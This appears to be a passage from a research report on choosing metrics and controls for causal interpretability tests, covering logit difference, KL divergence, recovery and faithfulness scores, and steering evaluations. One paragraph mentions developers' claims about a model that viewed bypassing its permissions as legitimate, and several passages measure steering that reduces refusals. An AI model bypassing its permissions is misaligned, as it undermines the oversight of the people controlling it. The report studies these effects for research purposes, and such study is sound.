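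KL divergence reflects every kind of change but not its direction, so it gives the full switch and the general damage almost the same score. It can also stay small when the probability of a rare answer changes by a large factor. If *are* goes from 0.01% to 0.1%, with the added probability taken from *is*, the logit difference rises by 2.3 while KL is only 0.0007. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) shows that unless every probability stays above some minimum, the logits can differ by any amount even when KL is small. KL is most useful for claims that an edit left other outputs unchanged, or that part of a model reproduces the behaviour of the whole.

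Top-answer accuracy suits a claim that predicts which answer should rank first. It misses shifts too small to change the top answer, and some margins are too large for any reasonable edit to overcome. Accuracy and logit difference can therefore give very different results. For example, the direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2's layer 8 nearly halved the logit difference but seldom changed the answer.

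### What two units of log-odds are worth

The *log-odds* of an answer is log(p / (1 − p)), which compares the answer with everything else the model might write. With only two possible answers, it equals the logit difference. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, prove that adding c to an answer's logit, with the other logits fixed, raises its log-odds by exactly c. The effect on its probability depends on the starting point. Adding 2 gives:

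| Before | After | Change in probability | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.9% | 5.9 points | 1.94 |
| 50% | 88.1% | 38.1 points | 0.57 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 points | 0.01 |

Measured by probability, the same increase in an answer's logit can look more than 40 times as effective when the answer starts at 50% as when it starts at 99%. Log-probability corrects this distortion when the probability is low, but not when it is high. In an example from Wang and colleagues, raising an answer from 99% to 99.9999% takes an increase of 9.22 in its logit but barely changes its probability or log-probability.

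If a researcher averages the change in probability over prompts, the prompts on which the model was undecided will dominate the average, and those on which it was confident will contribute almost nothing. The effect of a steering vector could then seem to differ between two sets of prompts only because one set is harder.

Heimersheim and Nanda argue for the logit difference partly on the grounds that attention heads and MLPs add to the running sum. A component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 therefore always has the same effect on the logit difference, while its effect on probability depends on the rest of the model. (This ignores a rescaling step before the final matrix.) The argument is strongest for components that write directly to the output. An edit at an early layer passes through many nonlinear steps, so its effect on the logits may not be constant.

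In their example, they patch GPT-2 Medium layer by layer on the prompt *The Eiffel tower is located in the city of*. The correct answer's rank changes abruptly around layer 15, but its probability jumps around layer 17, where the logit difference increases only modestly. Its log-probability levels off soon after that. A researcher looking for the layer where the model retrieves the fact could pick a different one depending on the metric.

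Log-odds is not always the better scale. An answer whose probability rises from 0.0001% to 0.001% gains 2.3 in log-odds, but users will still almost never see that answer. If the claim is that a vector makes a model refuse more often, the probability of refusal is the quantity of interest, and log-odds can help explain why that probability changed more on some prompts than others.

### How the metric changed two findings about GPT-2

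The usual advice on these metrics comes from two guides to activation patching, published in 2023 and 2024. Patching experiments normally use a *clean* prompt, on which the model gives the answer under study, and a *corrupted* prompt, on which it doesn't. The researcher copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run and measures how much this restores the answer.

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) applied different metrics to the same interventions. One experiment tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL with prompts such as *The Eiffel Tower is in*. They corrupted the prompts either by swapping in another subject, such as *The Colosseum*, or by adding random noise to the subject's tokens. Then they restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time and compared the effects at the subject's last token with those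 at its middle tokens. The ratios below are the total effect at the last token divided by that at the middle tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Another subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

An earlier study corrupted the input with noise, measured probability, and concluded that the model processes facts at the subject's last token. By logit difference, the last token matters only slightly more than the middle tokens under one type of corruption, and less under the other. Nobody knows the tokens' true relative importance, so the experiment can't show which metric is right, but it does show that a claim about where a model stores something can depend on the metric.

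Their other experiment tested two attention heads in GPT-2 Small that push against the right answer. These heads lower the logit of the correct name in the sentences about Mary and John that Makelov and colleagues also used. Zhang and Nanda corrupted each sentence by changing the repeated name, which left the original answer with an average probability of only 3%. Restoring a harmful head could therefore lower that probability by at most 3 points. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which for probability meant a fall of at least 2.7 points. Restoring one of the two heads lowered the probability by 2.2 points, so that metric missed it, while the logit difference and KL both detected it. A stronger corruption, which replaced all the names with unrelated ones, reduced the answer's probability before patching to 0.05%. Probability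 then missed both heads, but the logit difference still detected them.

The same floor affects tests of represented properties. If a model gives an answer 1% of the time, even a vector that strongly suppresses the answer can lower its probability by at most one percentage point.

Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference and generally advise against probability, but they consider KL a reasonable choice for finding circuits. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using several metrics, since each is quick to compute once the model has run, and trusting logit difference most where the metrics disagree. They distinguish exploration, which looks for components that matter, from confirmation, which tests a specific hypothesis. Metrics that respond smoothly are more important in exploration, because many components make partial contributions that accuracy would miss. In confirmation, they expect all metrics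 to agree and consider accuracy a good fit.

Testing a causal claim is a form of confirmation, so their preference for logit difference matters less here than people who cite it often assume. Their expectation that the metrics will agree also holds best for large effects. In the table of four edits, the metrics agree only on the full switch.

### The case for KL in circuit discovery

A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections that supposedly carries out a particular task. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for circuits with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts from the whole model G and works backwards from the output. At each connection it substitutes the activation from a corrupted prompt, and it removes the connection for good if

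D_KL(G‖H_new) − D_KL(G‖H) < τ

where H is the current circuit, H_new is the circuit without that connection, and τ is a threshold.

KL divergence can be preferable to logit difference because it is never negative and doesn't require anyone to specify the answers. A partial circuit's logit difference can exceed the full model's, since removing a harmful component improves the score. In one run that used logit difference, it ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 around a reference value of 3.55. Whether the algorithm kept a component could depend on whether the circuit's logit difference was above or below the model's at that moment.

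The ACDC paper also measured how well each search recovered circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the task with two names, ACDC scored 0.87 with KL and 0.59 with the logit difference. On a task about completing years, it scored 0.85 with KL and 0.46 with a difference in probabilities. But a second search method did slightly better on the names task with the logit difference (0.84 against 0.79), so KL's advantage depends partly on the search method. The hand-found circuits may also contain errors. Even with KL, ACDC recovered the harmful heads only at very small thresholds.

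The recommendations conflict less than they seem to because they serve different goals. ACDC searches for a part of the model that behaves like the whole, so any deviation counts as an error. Someone who edits grammatical number expects the output to change in one particular way, and KL cannot confirm that it did. When testing such an edit, KL is more useful on sentences that the edit should not affect.

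### What more recent studies use

Zhang and Nanda tested models of at most 6 billion parameters, and current models are far larger. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 still use the logit difference, often alongside another metric. In *For What Reason?*, Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026) tested how Llama and Mistral choose between *able* and *unable* in sentences such as *He slept well last night, yet he was … to run this morning*. They define a normalised logit difference, but their patching plots show changes in probability, so some abrupt transitions between layers may look more gradual if plotted in logits.

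When a question has more than two possible answers, researchers have to choose what to compare an answer's logit with. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares the change in the correct option's logit with the change in the average over four options, and also checks whether the correct option comes first. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) takes the logit of the model's original confidence level, such as "highly likely", minus the average logit of the nine other levels. It also reports how often the first token changes.

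An average over alternatives can be misleading because it gives implausible alternatives the same weight as likely ones. Suppose one level has a probability of 50%, a second has 49.2%, and the other eight have 0.1% each. An edit that lowers the logits of those eight by 3 raises the average-based score by 2.67, but the first level's probability increases only from 50% to 50.4%. The log-odds rise by only 0.015 because they weight each alternative by its probability.

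### Recovery scores

A change of 2 in the logit difference is large if the clean and corrupted prompts differ by 2.5 and small if they differ by 20. Researchers therefore often report *normalised recovery*:

recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupt) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupt)

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it closed the whole gap. Scores can fall below 0 or exceed 1.

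The formula becomes unstable when the denominator is small. Suppose a patch closes 2 units of a 4-unit gap in logit difference on one sentence, which is 50%. On another sentence the gap is only 0.1, and the patch raises the logit difference by 1, which is 1,000%. The average of the two percentages is 525%. Dividing the total change by the total gap gives 3/4.1, or 73%. This second method is usually safer because a sentence with a tiny gap can't dominate the result, although sentences with large gaps count for more.

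Another remedy is to exclude sentences with small gaps. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) applied such a filter in one patching test and kept 229 of 256 pairs. Like any screening on unedited runs, this filter is fair but limits the result to inputs that the model separates clearly. The researcher should fix the cutoff in advance and report how many inputs it removed.

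The choice of corrupted prompt also affects the score. On the task with two names, Zhang and Nanda restored a group of attention heads that pass later heads information about which name to avoid. Recovery was 1.04 when they corrupted the sentence by swapping names and 0.49 when they used noise. They suspect that noise removes this information and also disrupts the later heads, so restoring the earlier heads is not enough.

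The direction of patching matters for a similar reason. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the originals were necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that produces the answer only if two activations, A and B, are both intact. Restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone destroys the answer. If either A or B is enough, the results are reversed. Finding no effect in one direction is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use an activation.

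### Faithfulness scores depend on the set-up

The same kind of percentage measures *faithfulness*, or how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behavior. The researcher disables everything outside the circuit and divides the remaining logit difference by the full model's. The best-known example is the circuit for the two-name task in GPT-2 Small, which originally scored 87%.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, remeasured that circuit with small changes in method. They disabled connections instead of whole components, replaced activations with values from another sentence instead of an average, and intervened at all token positions instead of selected ones. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Disabling connections at the selected positions, which best matches the original hypothesis, gave a median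 score well over 100%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging also gave substantially higher scores than calculating one percentage from the averages.

Scores varied widely between sentences even with a fixed method, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. An average near 100% can therefore combine sentences where the circuit greatly overshoots the model with others where it does the opposite of what the model does.

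Some of this variation reflects real differences in what each method tests. Miller and colleagues show this with a small model compiled from a known program that reports the proportion of x's so far in a string. One of the model's connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every string. The connection seems essential when it is set to zero, because that destroys the position information, but it seems irrelevant when its value is replaced with the one from another string, because nothing changes. Both results are correct, and which one matters depends on whether keeping track of position counts as part of the task.

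Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, tried to standardise the calculation. Their formula subtracts the score of an empty circuit ∅, in which everything is disabled:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, C is the circuit and N is the full model. If the full model scores 3.5, the circuit 2.0 and the empty circuit 0.5, the simple ratio is 57% but f is 50%.

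CPR and CMD measure two goals that earlier studies had often mixed. CPR is the area under f as the circuit grows from almost nothing to the whole model. Higher is better, which rewards finding components that help with the task. CMD is the area between f and 1, and lower is better, which rewards matching the model, including any components that hurt performance on the task.

CPR and CMD scores can differ widely. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one method scored 3.20 on CPR and 0.04 on CMD for the two-name task in Gemma-2. (A random circuit scores about 0.7 on CMD.) The two scores must come from different selections of components, because a curve that averages 3.2 is at least 2.2 away from 1 on average. A circuit that recovers 320% of the model's preference for the right name leaves out the components that normally reduce that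 preference, so it isn't a faithful account of how the model chooses.

*Query Circuits* (2025) offers a bounded alternative that penalises too much and too little equally. If r is the fraction of the clean-to-corrupted gap that a circuit recovers, the score is

1 − min(|1 − r|, 1)

Recoveries of 50% and 150% both score 0.5, and a recovery of 320% scores 0. This scoring prevents outliers from dominating an average but hides how extreme they are.

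Using a standard formula still leaves other choices to make. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) changed two settings of one discovery method on a version of Llama, namely how it combined scores across examples and which replacement values it used. The resulting circuit had a Jaccard similarity of 0.086 with the reference circuit, meaning the two shared under 9% of the connections that appeared in either. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size to check faithfulness against a separate criterion, how well each circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on unseen prompts. It counts a misranking when the circuit with the better faithfulness score does worse on that criterion.

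Mueller and colleagues concede that "No choice of m is perfect" and note that the metric helps to define the task. Both points also apply to a test of a single direction. A claim that steering "recovers 80%" of an effect means little without the two baselines, the method of averaging and the spread across prompts. It is also worth repeating the calculation with one or two other reasonable set-ups to check whether the conclusion holds.

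### Answers of more than one token

Most of this research uses answers that fit in one token. Mueller and colleagues even left two models out of their arithmetic tests of circuits because those models split numbers into separate digits. Refusals, explanations and statements of belief are longer, and their log-probability is a sum:

log P(y_1 … y_n | x) = Σ log P(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1})

Each extra token can only lower the total log-probability, so longer answers tend to score worse. *Length normalisation* divides the total by the number of tokens, which can reverse the ranking. Suppose *No.* has two tokens and a total of −1.5, while *I can't help with that.* has six tokens and a total of −3.0. The short answer is about 4.5 times as probable, but the long one has the better average (−0.5 against −0.75). If the claim is about which answer the model will write, the total is the correct metric.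 Words such as *that*, which are almost certain given the earlier words, raise the long answer's average.

Length matters less when the researcher compares the same answer with and without an edit. Plotting the change at each token then helps, because the calculation scores each token given the earlier words of the answer, even if the model would have written something else. Most of the choice between two answers usually happens at the first token where they differ. Scoring only the first token of each answer can miss it, since *I can help* and *I can't help* may start with the same token.

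*Calibration*, in this context, means correcting for how likely an answer is regardless of the question. One version subtracts the answer's log-probability after a neutral prompt:

calibrated score = log P(y | x) − log P(y | neutral prompt)

To test an edit, the researcher should also apply it to the neutral prompt. Otherwise, an edit that makes the model say *yes* to everything, without changing its reasoning, will look like a change in its answer to the question being tested. A calibrated score suits claims about what an edit changed better than claims about how often a behaviour will occur, because it is not the log-probability of anything the model will write.

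A model can also express one answer in many ways. Suppose an edit moves *I can't* from 60% to 10% and *I'm sorry* from 10% to 60%. The log-probability of *I can't* falls by 1.8, although the model refuses just as often. The solution is to add up the probabilities of all the phrases in a set A that express one answer, do the same for a set B that expresses the other, and compare the totals:

log Σ_{y∈A} P(y | x) − log Σ_{y∈B} P(y | x)

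The researcher should sum the probabilities in each set before taking the logarithm, because averaging the log-probabilities would let one very unlikely paraphrase dominate. No phrase in a set should be the beginning of another, since the probability of *I can't* already includes the probability of every continuation. The researcher should choose the sets before seeing any edited output and report how much of the total probability they cover. If both sets together cover 3%, the score compares phrases that the model rarely produces.

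Simple versions of this are already in use. Wang and colleagues count upper- and lower-case forms of a word as the same answer. *Beyond Patching* (2026) has a task in which the model must complete a year so that it is later than the one in the prompt. The paper adds up the probabilities of all later years, subtracts those of all earlier or equal years, and reports the result alongside the logit difference.

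*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, avoids the problem in another way. A reward model gives a whole response a single score, so the library measures the fraction of the score difference between a preferred and a rejected response that disappears after patching. This works only for models that produce such a score, and it still has the problem of small denominators.

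A yes-or-no question may not measure the same thing as the long answer it replaces. In *LLMs are Bayesian*, the researchers asked a model whether a value exceeded a threshold and scored the logits of *Yes* and *No*. These did not match the probabilities that the test was meant to track. Patching in the final hidden state from another run still reproduced that run's outputs, so the patch had worked and the mismatch came from the form of the question. The researchers therefore used the probabilities of direct continuations for their main tests.

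### Matching the metric to the claim

| Claim | Suitable metric | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses a representation to choose between two given answers | Logit difference | Each answer's log-probability separately, in case only the wrong answer got worse |
| An edit makes one answer more or less likely | Log-odds of that answer | Whether related answers moved with it |
| An edit changes how often users will see an answer | Probability | Starting probability, since values near 0% or 100% leave little room |
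| An edited value should lead to a specific answer | Top-answer accuracy | Logit difference, for shifts that stop short of the threshold |
| A component works against an answer | Logit difference | Log-probabilities, to see which answer moved |
| An edit leaves unrelated outputs alone | KL divergence on unrelated prompts | Rare but important answers, which KL can miss |
| A circuit reproduces the model's choice between two answers | Distance of normalised recovery from 1 | Spread across prompts, and other ways of disabling the rest |
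| A circuit reproduces the model's whole output | KL divergence from the full model | Components that push against the answer |
| An edit changes an answer that the model can phrase in many ways | Log-odds between two sets of phrases | How much of the total probability the sets cover |

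## When generated behaviour should decide

Log-probability metrics score answers that a researcher chose in advance, but users see only what the model writes. A steering vector does not make anyone safer if it raises the log-odds of a refusal but the model still writes the requested malware.

Some researchers therefore want behaviour to be the general test of interpretability. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) calls intervention a fundamental goal of the field. If a feature encodes references to Paris, strengthening it should make the model write about Paris. The researchers' own probes show why they distrust internal measures. The probes for ten simple topics, such as coffee and yoga, classified every training and test sentence correctly, but steering with them took much larger edits than steering with the logit lens, probably because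 they had learned accidental features of the training sentences.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made the same comparison for 500 concepts on two sizes of Gemma-2. For detection, it reports the AUROC, the probability that a text containing the concept scores higher than one that doesn't (0.5 is chance). For steering, the model answered ten ordinary instructions per concept at 14 strengths. A judge model gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. The benchmark used half the instructions to choose the strength and the other half to test it.

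| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

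The linear probe is among the best detectors but barely steers the model. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detect a concept greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. Detection scores would therefore have been a poor guide for anyone choosing how to control a model.

But prompting came first, and a prompt makes no claim about any direction in the activations. The steering score shows how well a method changes the text, whatever route it takes. (Some newer steering methods now beat prompting on this score, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, though with more side effects.)

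### Does an internal account help predict behaviour?

An account of a model's internals could also be judged by how well it predicts what the model will do. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CHIVE, an automated pipeline developed through Anthropic's fellowship programme. CHIVE samples 30 responses to each of many prompts, mostly from real users, and flags unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short function, *randomNum(max, min)*, in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the parameters *a* and *b* cut this to 1 in 30, so the misleading names were a cause of the error.

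Each experiment yields a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. The claim counts as true if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and false if it moved by 15 or less. Claude Opus 4.8 read the transcripts and estimated the probability that each of 1,294 claims about Gemma was true, with an AUROC of 0.814. When it could also consult one of three tools that read Gemma's activations (a sparse autoencoder, a model trained to answer questions about activations, or a model trained to describe them in words), its AUROC was between 0.808 and 0.812. The tools didn't improve GPT-5.5's predictions either, and two of them made Gemini 3.1 Pro's predictions worse.

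The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but both were mostly visible in the transcript already. The verbal descriptions explicitly connected the two in only 3 of the 479 claims where the edit mattered, so the predictor had to guess at causes from what appeared together. This is the gap between information that can be read from a model and information the model uses.

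This is good evidence that, for behaviours of this kind, the tools added nothing to a careful reading of the transcript. It is weaker evidence about causal tests of representations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and patching because changing the model's internals comes close to running the experiment whose result the predictor has to guess. They also studied fairly simple behaviours whose causes a prompt edit could isolate.

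Even so, the result is relevant to claims that developers make about their own models. On Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Karvonen and colleagues discuss the statement that a model viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them had it viewed doing so as illegitimate, which is a prediction about behaviour. They consider causal claims based on such readings suggestive at most, and would ideally check them by intervening on the prompt or the activations.

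### Why probabilities and text come apart

Suppose an edit lowers the probability that an answer opens with a refusal from 90% to 60%. The log-odds fall by 1.8, a substantial effect, but the model still refuses every time under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

Random sampling would reveal the change, but it adds noise. With 30 responses per condition and rates near 50%, the difference between two measured rates has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Bhalla and colleagues suggest also measuring the probability of words related to the target concept, which can reveal an effect that happens not to appear in the sampled responses.

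Long answers can magnify a tiny per-token effect. If an edit raises the chance of writing *yoga* from 0.1% to 0.5% per token, the chance that the word appears somewhere in a 200-token answer rises from 18% to 63%, assuming the tokens are independent. A metric that scored only the first token would miss this. Long answers can also undo an effect, for example when a model begins with *I can't* and then helps anyway.

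A model's earlier output becomes part of its input. After a steered model generates *are*, plural pronouns in the next sentence may result from that word rather than from the edited activation. One can check by copying the beginning of the steered answer into an unedited run and letting the model continue. If the continuation is much the same as in the steered run, the text alone can sustain the effect.

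Answer format causes further mismatches. In multiple-choice tests, researchers often take the letter with the highest first-token probability as the model's answer. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared this letter with the answer that instruction-tuned models then wrote, and found large mismatches. The paper highlights sensitive questions, which models often refuse to answer. A model about to write *I'm sorry* still gives each letter some small probability, and the metric counts the most probable letter as its answer. According to *Look at the Text* (2024), the mismatch persists even when the prompt tells the model to start with the letter. Both papers studied models that are now old, but the check is easy to repeat on a new one.

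Steering can also stop a model from finishing its response. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) compared each prompt's responses under negative steering, no steering and positive steering. Raj excluded 12 of the 288 sets because at least one response was still running after 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, which lost 7 of its 24 refusal prompts and 5 of its 24 hallucination prompts. Excluding these sets filters the data by a consequence of steering. It would be safer to count unfinished responses as failures, or at least to report the result both ways.

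Finally, the grader makes mistakes. If it recognises 90% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 5% of other answers, a true hallucination rate of 10% will appear as 13.5%. If steering garbles the text without adding hallucinations, and the grader then wrongly flags 30% of other answers, the measured rate rises to 36% although the true rate is still 10%.

In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) noticed that strong steering often produced nonsense that a judge could mistake for hallucination. They therefore accepted a layer and strength only if more than 28 of 32 validation responses were at least somewhat fluent. This rule rejects whole settings before the final test, so it doesn't remove inconvenient test responses. Word counts also need a check on coherence. Bhalla and colleagues counted steering as successful if the topic word appeared, and one steered model named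 its favourite song as *Yoga, Yoga, Yoga* and then repeated the word until the end. They scored coherence separately, using a judge whose ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.71 to 0.94, depending on which model wrote the text.

A reference answer makes grading much more reliable. Chandak, Goel and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 grade answers to maths problems in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025). Its agreement with a rule-based checker was 0.72 without the correct answer and 0.98 with it (Scott's π, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Refusal and flattery have no single correct answer, so researchers have to check the grader against a hand-labelled sample. The sample should include edited responses, because the grader's error rate is most likely to change on those.

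### Multiple choice against open-ended answers

On the same maths problems, the agreement between the model's multiple-choice results and the correctness of its free answers was only 0.26. Choosing from a list is easier than producing an answer. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question, and it scored 41% on a benchmark where guessing gives about 10%.

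For steering, the evidence is mixed. Raj built vectors for several behaviours from two-option questions, chose the layer and strength on the same kind of question, and then tested three of the behaviours in open-ended text. A judge that did not know which responses had been steered scored them from 0 to 4:

| Behaviour | Steered against it | No steering | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless) | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
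| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering also controlled sycophancy in open-ended text. It could reduce refusals but not increase them. Steering in either direction slightly increased hallucination, which looks more like mild damage than control. Raj did not check the judge against human ratings, so the small differences deserve little weight.

By contrast, *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) found that the difference between averages was the best method for most datasets in both formats. This is compatible with Raj's results because the study built new vectors from open-ended answers, whereas Raj reused vectors built from multiple-choice questions. A multiple-choice test may also rank methods correctly but still give the wrong result for a particular vector.

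Hundia and colleagues found that layers that separated the training examples well were usually good places to steer, in both multiple-choice and open-ended formats. They also tested whether activations could show if steering had worked on an individual response. They ran each finished response through the unsteered model and projected its activation onto the steering direction. For three of five behaviours, the sign of the projection matched the multiple-choice answer almost perfectly, but in open-ended text the match varied widely between behaviours and models. An internal readout that tracks behaviour in multiple choice therefore can't replace reading the open-ended text.

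Most of these comparisons both remove the options from the prompt and switch the measurement from a choice between letters to free text. *My Answer is C* kept the question fixed, so its mismatch comes from the measurement alone. The options can also affect the result. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured logit differences on 40 datasets and found several in which steering moved almost half the inputs the wrong way. On some datasets, much of the variation depended on whether the desired answer was labelled A or B, or worded as Yes or No, and an open-ended prompt has no such labels.

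### Measuring side effects

A vector that makes a model less sycophantic but worse at arithmetic may not be worth using. Raj built this trade-off into the test. For each of seven behaviours on four models, Raj chose the layer using behavioural validation data, then chose the strength that gave the largest behavioural gain while keeping lost accuracy within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. The limit applied to benchmarks of academic knowledge, science questions and common sense, and the lower end of each confidence interval had to stay within it. Raj then froze both settings and tested them on new data, where the behavioural gain had to be clearly above zero and all three benchmarks had to stay within the limit again.

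| Allowed loss | Settings with any steering, out of 56 | Behaviour passed | Capabilities passed | Both passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 23 | 9 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 48 | 44 | 40 (72.7%) |

With a limit of 5 points, 43 of 56 (76.8%) passed both. "Behaviour" here means the probability of one option relative to the other, so it is a log-probability measure in this report's terms.

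The low pass rate at 1 point may partly reflect sampling uncertainty, as Raj acknowledges, and doesn't necessarily mean that steering did serious damage. On a 1,500-question benchmark, an edit that turns 30 right answers wrong and 30 wrong answers right has no net effect, but the 95% interval for the change in accuracy reaches down to about −1 point. Settings that barely passed on one set of questions will often fail on another.

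Checking the benchmarks also did not prevent losses on tasks they did not cover. With the 3-point limit, the frozen settings lowered accuracy on grade-school maths problems by an average of 10.24 points and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 6.63%. The maths test had only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear for 14 of the 56 settings. Researchers who claim that steering "preserves capabilities" should therefore say which capabilities they tested.

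Yang and colleagues used a wider set of measures, covering fluency, knowledge, reasoning, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. They tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, and averaged eleven measures of damage. No activation steering method made the target concept stronger in the output than their main prompting method did without also causing more damage on average. An equal-weight average can hide a serious loss on one measure, so the separate scores matter too.

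Side effects can also grow when the prompts change. With the difference between averages as the vector on Gemma-2-2B, concept expression rose by almost the same amount for English prompts (0.314) as for prompts in four other languages (0.309). But the loss in relevance to the instruction was 0.27 for English and 0.61 for the other languages, and the loss in fluency was 0.26 and 0.58. Someone who measured only concept expression would have concluded that the vector worked as well in the other languages as in English.

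### Which claims behaviour should decide

Generated behaviour should be the primary metric for claims of control. The test should use fresh prompts like those expected in use, frozen settings and a stated limit on side effects. A claim that a vector reduces refusals fails if the model refuses as often as before under the decoding method people will use, even if the log-odds changed.

For a claim about what a representation does, behaviour is an outcome to measure after checking that the edit changed the representation, because behaviour can't show that it did. Suppose the claim is that a model refuses partly because it represents a request as harmful. The edit passes its check, and the probability of refusal falls from 90% to 60%, but the model still refuses every time under greedy decoding. If other paths from the edit to refusal can be ruled out, this result supports the claim that the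 representation contributes to the decision, but not the stronger claim that removing the representation would stop the refusals.

Either kind of claim needs a test on whole responses if the behaviour it names, such as deception, takes paragraphs to unfold.

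## Controls for output bias and for the wrong location

Suppose steering along a grammatical-number direction raises the logit difference between *are* and *is* by 2. Comparing this with the unedited run shows only that the edit had an effect. Any disturbance of the same size might have had the same effect, the same edit might have worked at any layer, or the vector might just promote the word *are*. Each explanation implies a result for some other intervention, which the researcher can run as a control.

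| Control | Rival explanation it tests | What remains possible if the rival fails |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction of equal size | Any disturbance this large has the effect | Other meaningful directions work too |
| Another structured direction, such as tense | Any meaningful direction has the effect | The vector promotes the answer directly |
| Opposite sign | The edit damages the model, whichever way it points | The vector promotes the answer directly |
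| Equally optimised edit at another layer or head | The effect has little to do with this location | The location gives control but doesn't normally carry the property |
| Direct change to the output logits | The edit only makes one answer more likely | The vector promotes the answer indirectly, through later layers |
| Tasks the model already does well | The edit favours one answer whatever the question | The edit corrects a general preference between answers |

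The evidence for a claim is the difference between the edit's effect and the control's. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) applies this rule to a subspace found by distributed alignment search, and reports only that subspace's margin over a random subspace and other baselines.

### Directions of equal size

A random direction is an easy control to beat. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one typically has a magnitude of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so intervening on a random direction barely changes the directions that later layers use. This control can rule out the possibility that any intervention would disrupt the model, but not much else.

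The control also has to be the right size. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, set the length of every edit to a fixed fraction c of the activation's own length:

h′ = h + c‖h‖ · d/‖d‖

Steering with unscaled vectors seemed to work better in larger Qwen3 models, but the vectors' lengths ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation's length, with no clear relation to model size. The trend disappeared when the researchers corrected the units, the metric, or the choice of layer and strength.

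Wu and colleagues test each concept with three comparisons. A vector for Paris must raise log P(*Paris*) − log P(*Tokyo*), a vector for Tokyo must lower it, and random vectors must do neither. When they chose the layer and strength on other concepts, 71% to 100% of 24 concepts passed, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the direction matters. However, a vector that only raised the logit of *Paris* would also pass, and the layer they selected was always about 80% of the way through the model, where it is easier to raise a logit directly.

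Comparing a vector with other structured directions is a harder test than comparing it with random ones. Shih and colleagues compared function vectors with other directions of the same size. Llama responded selectively to the vector for the task, while Qwen responded to several structured directions, so the way a vector is built doesn't guarantee that its effect is specific.

Reversing the sign of a steering vector helps to detect damage. If adding v makes plural verbs more likely, subtracting it should make them less likely, whereas a disturbance that merely flattens the output will flatten it in both directions. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) used this test on vectors for mathematical concepts, feeding the steered text back through the unsteered model to measure how strongly it expressed each concept. At a low strength, 48 of 53 vectors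 moved their own concept the right way in a 32-billion-parameter model. In a separate test at high strength, subtracting a concept's vector no longer lowered its readout, and 94% of the words were connectives such as *So* and *Therefore*. Random directions did not produce these connectives, so the random control alone would have made this look like a specific effect.

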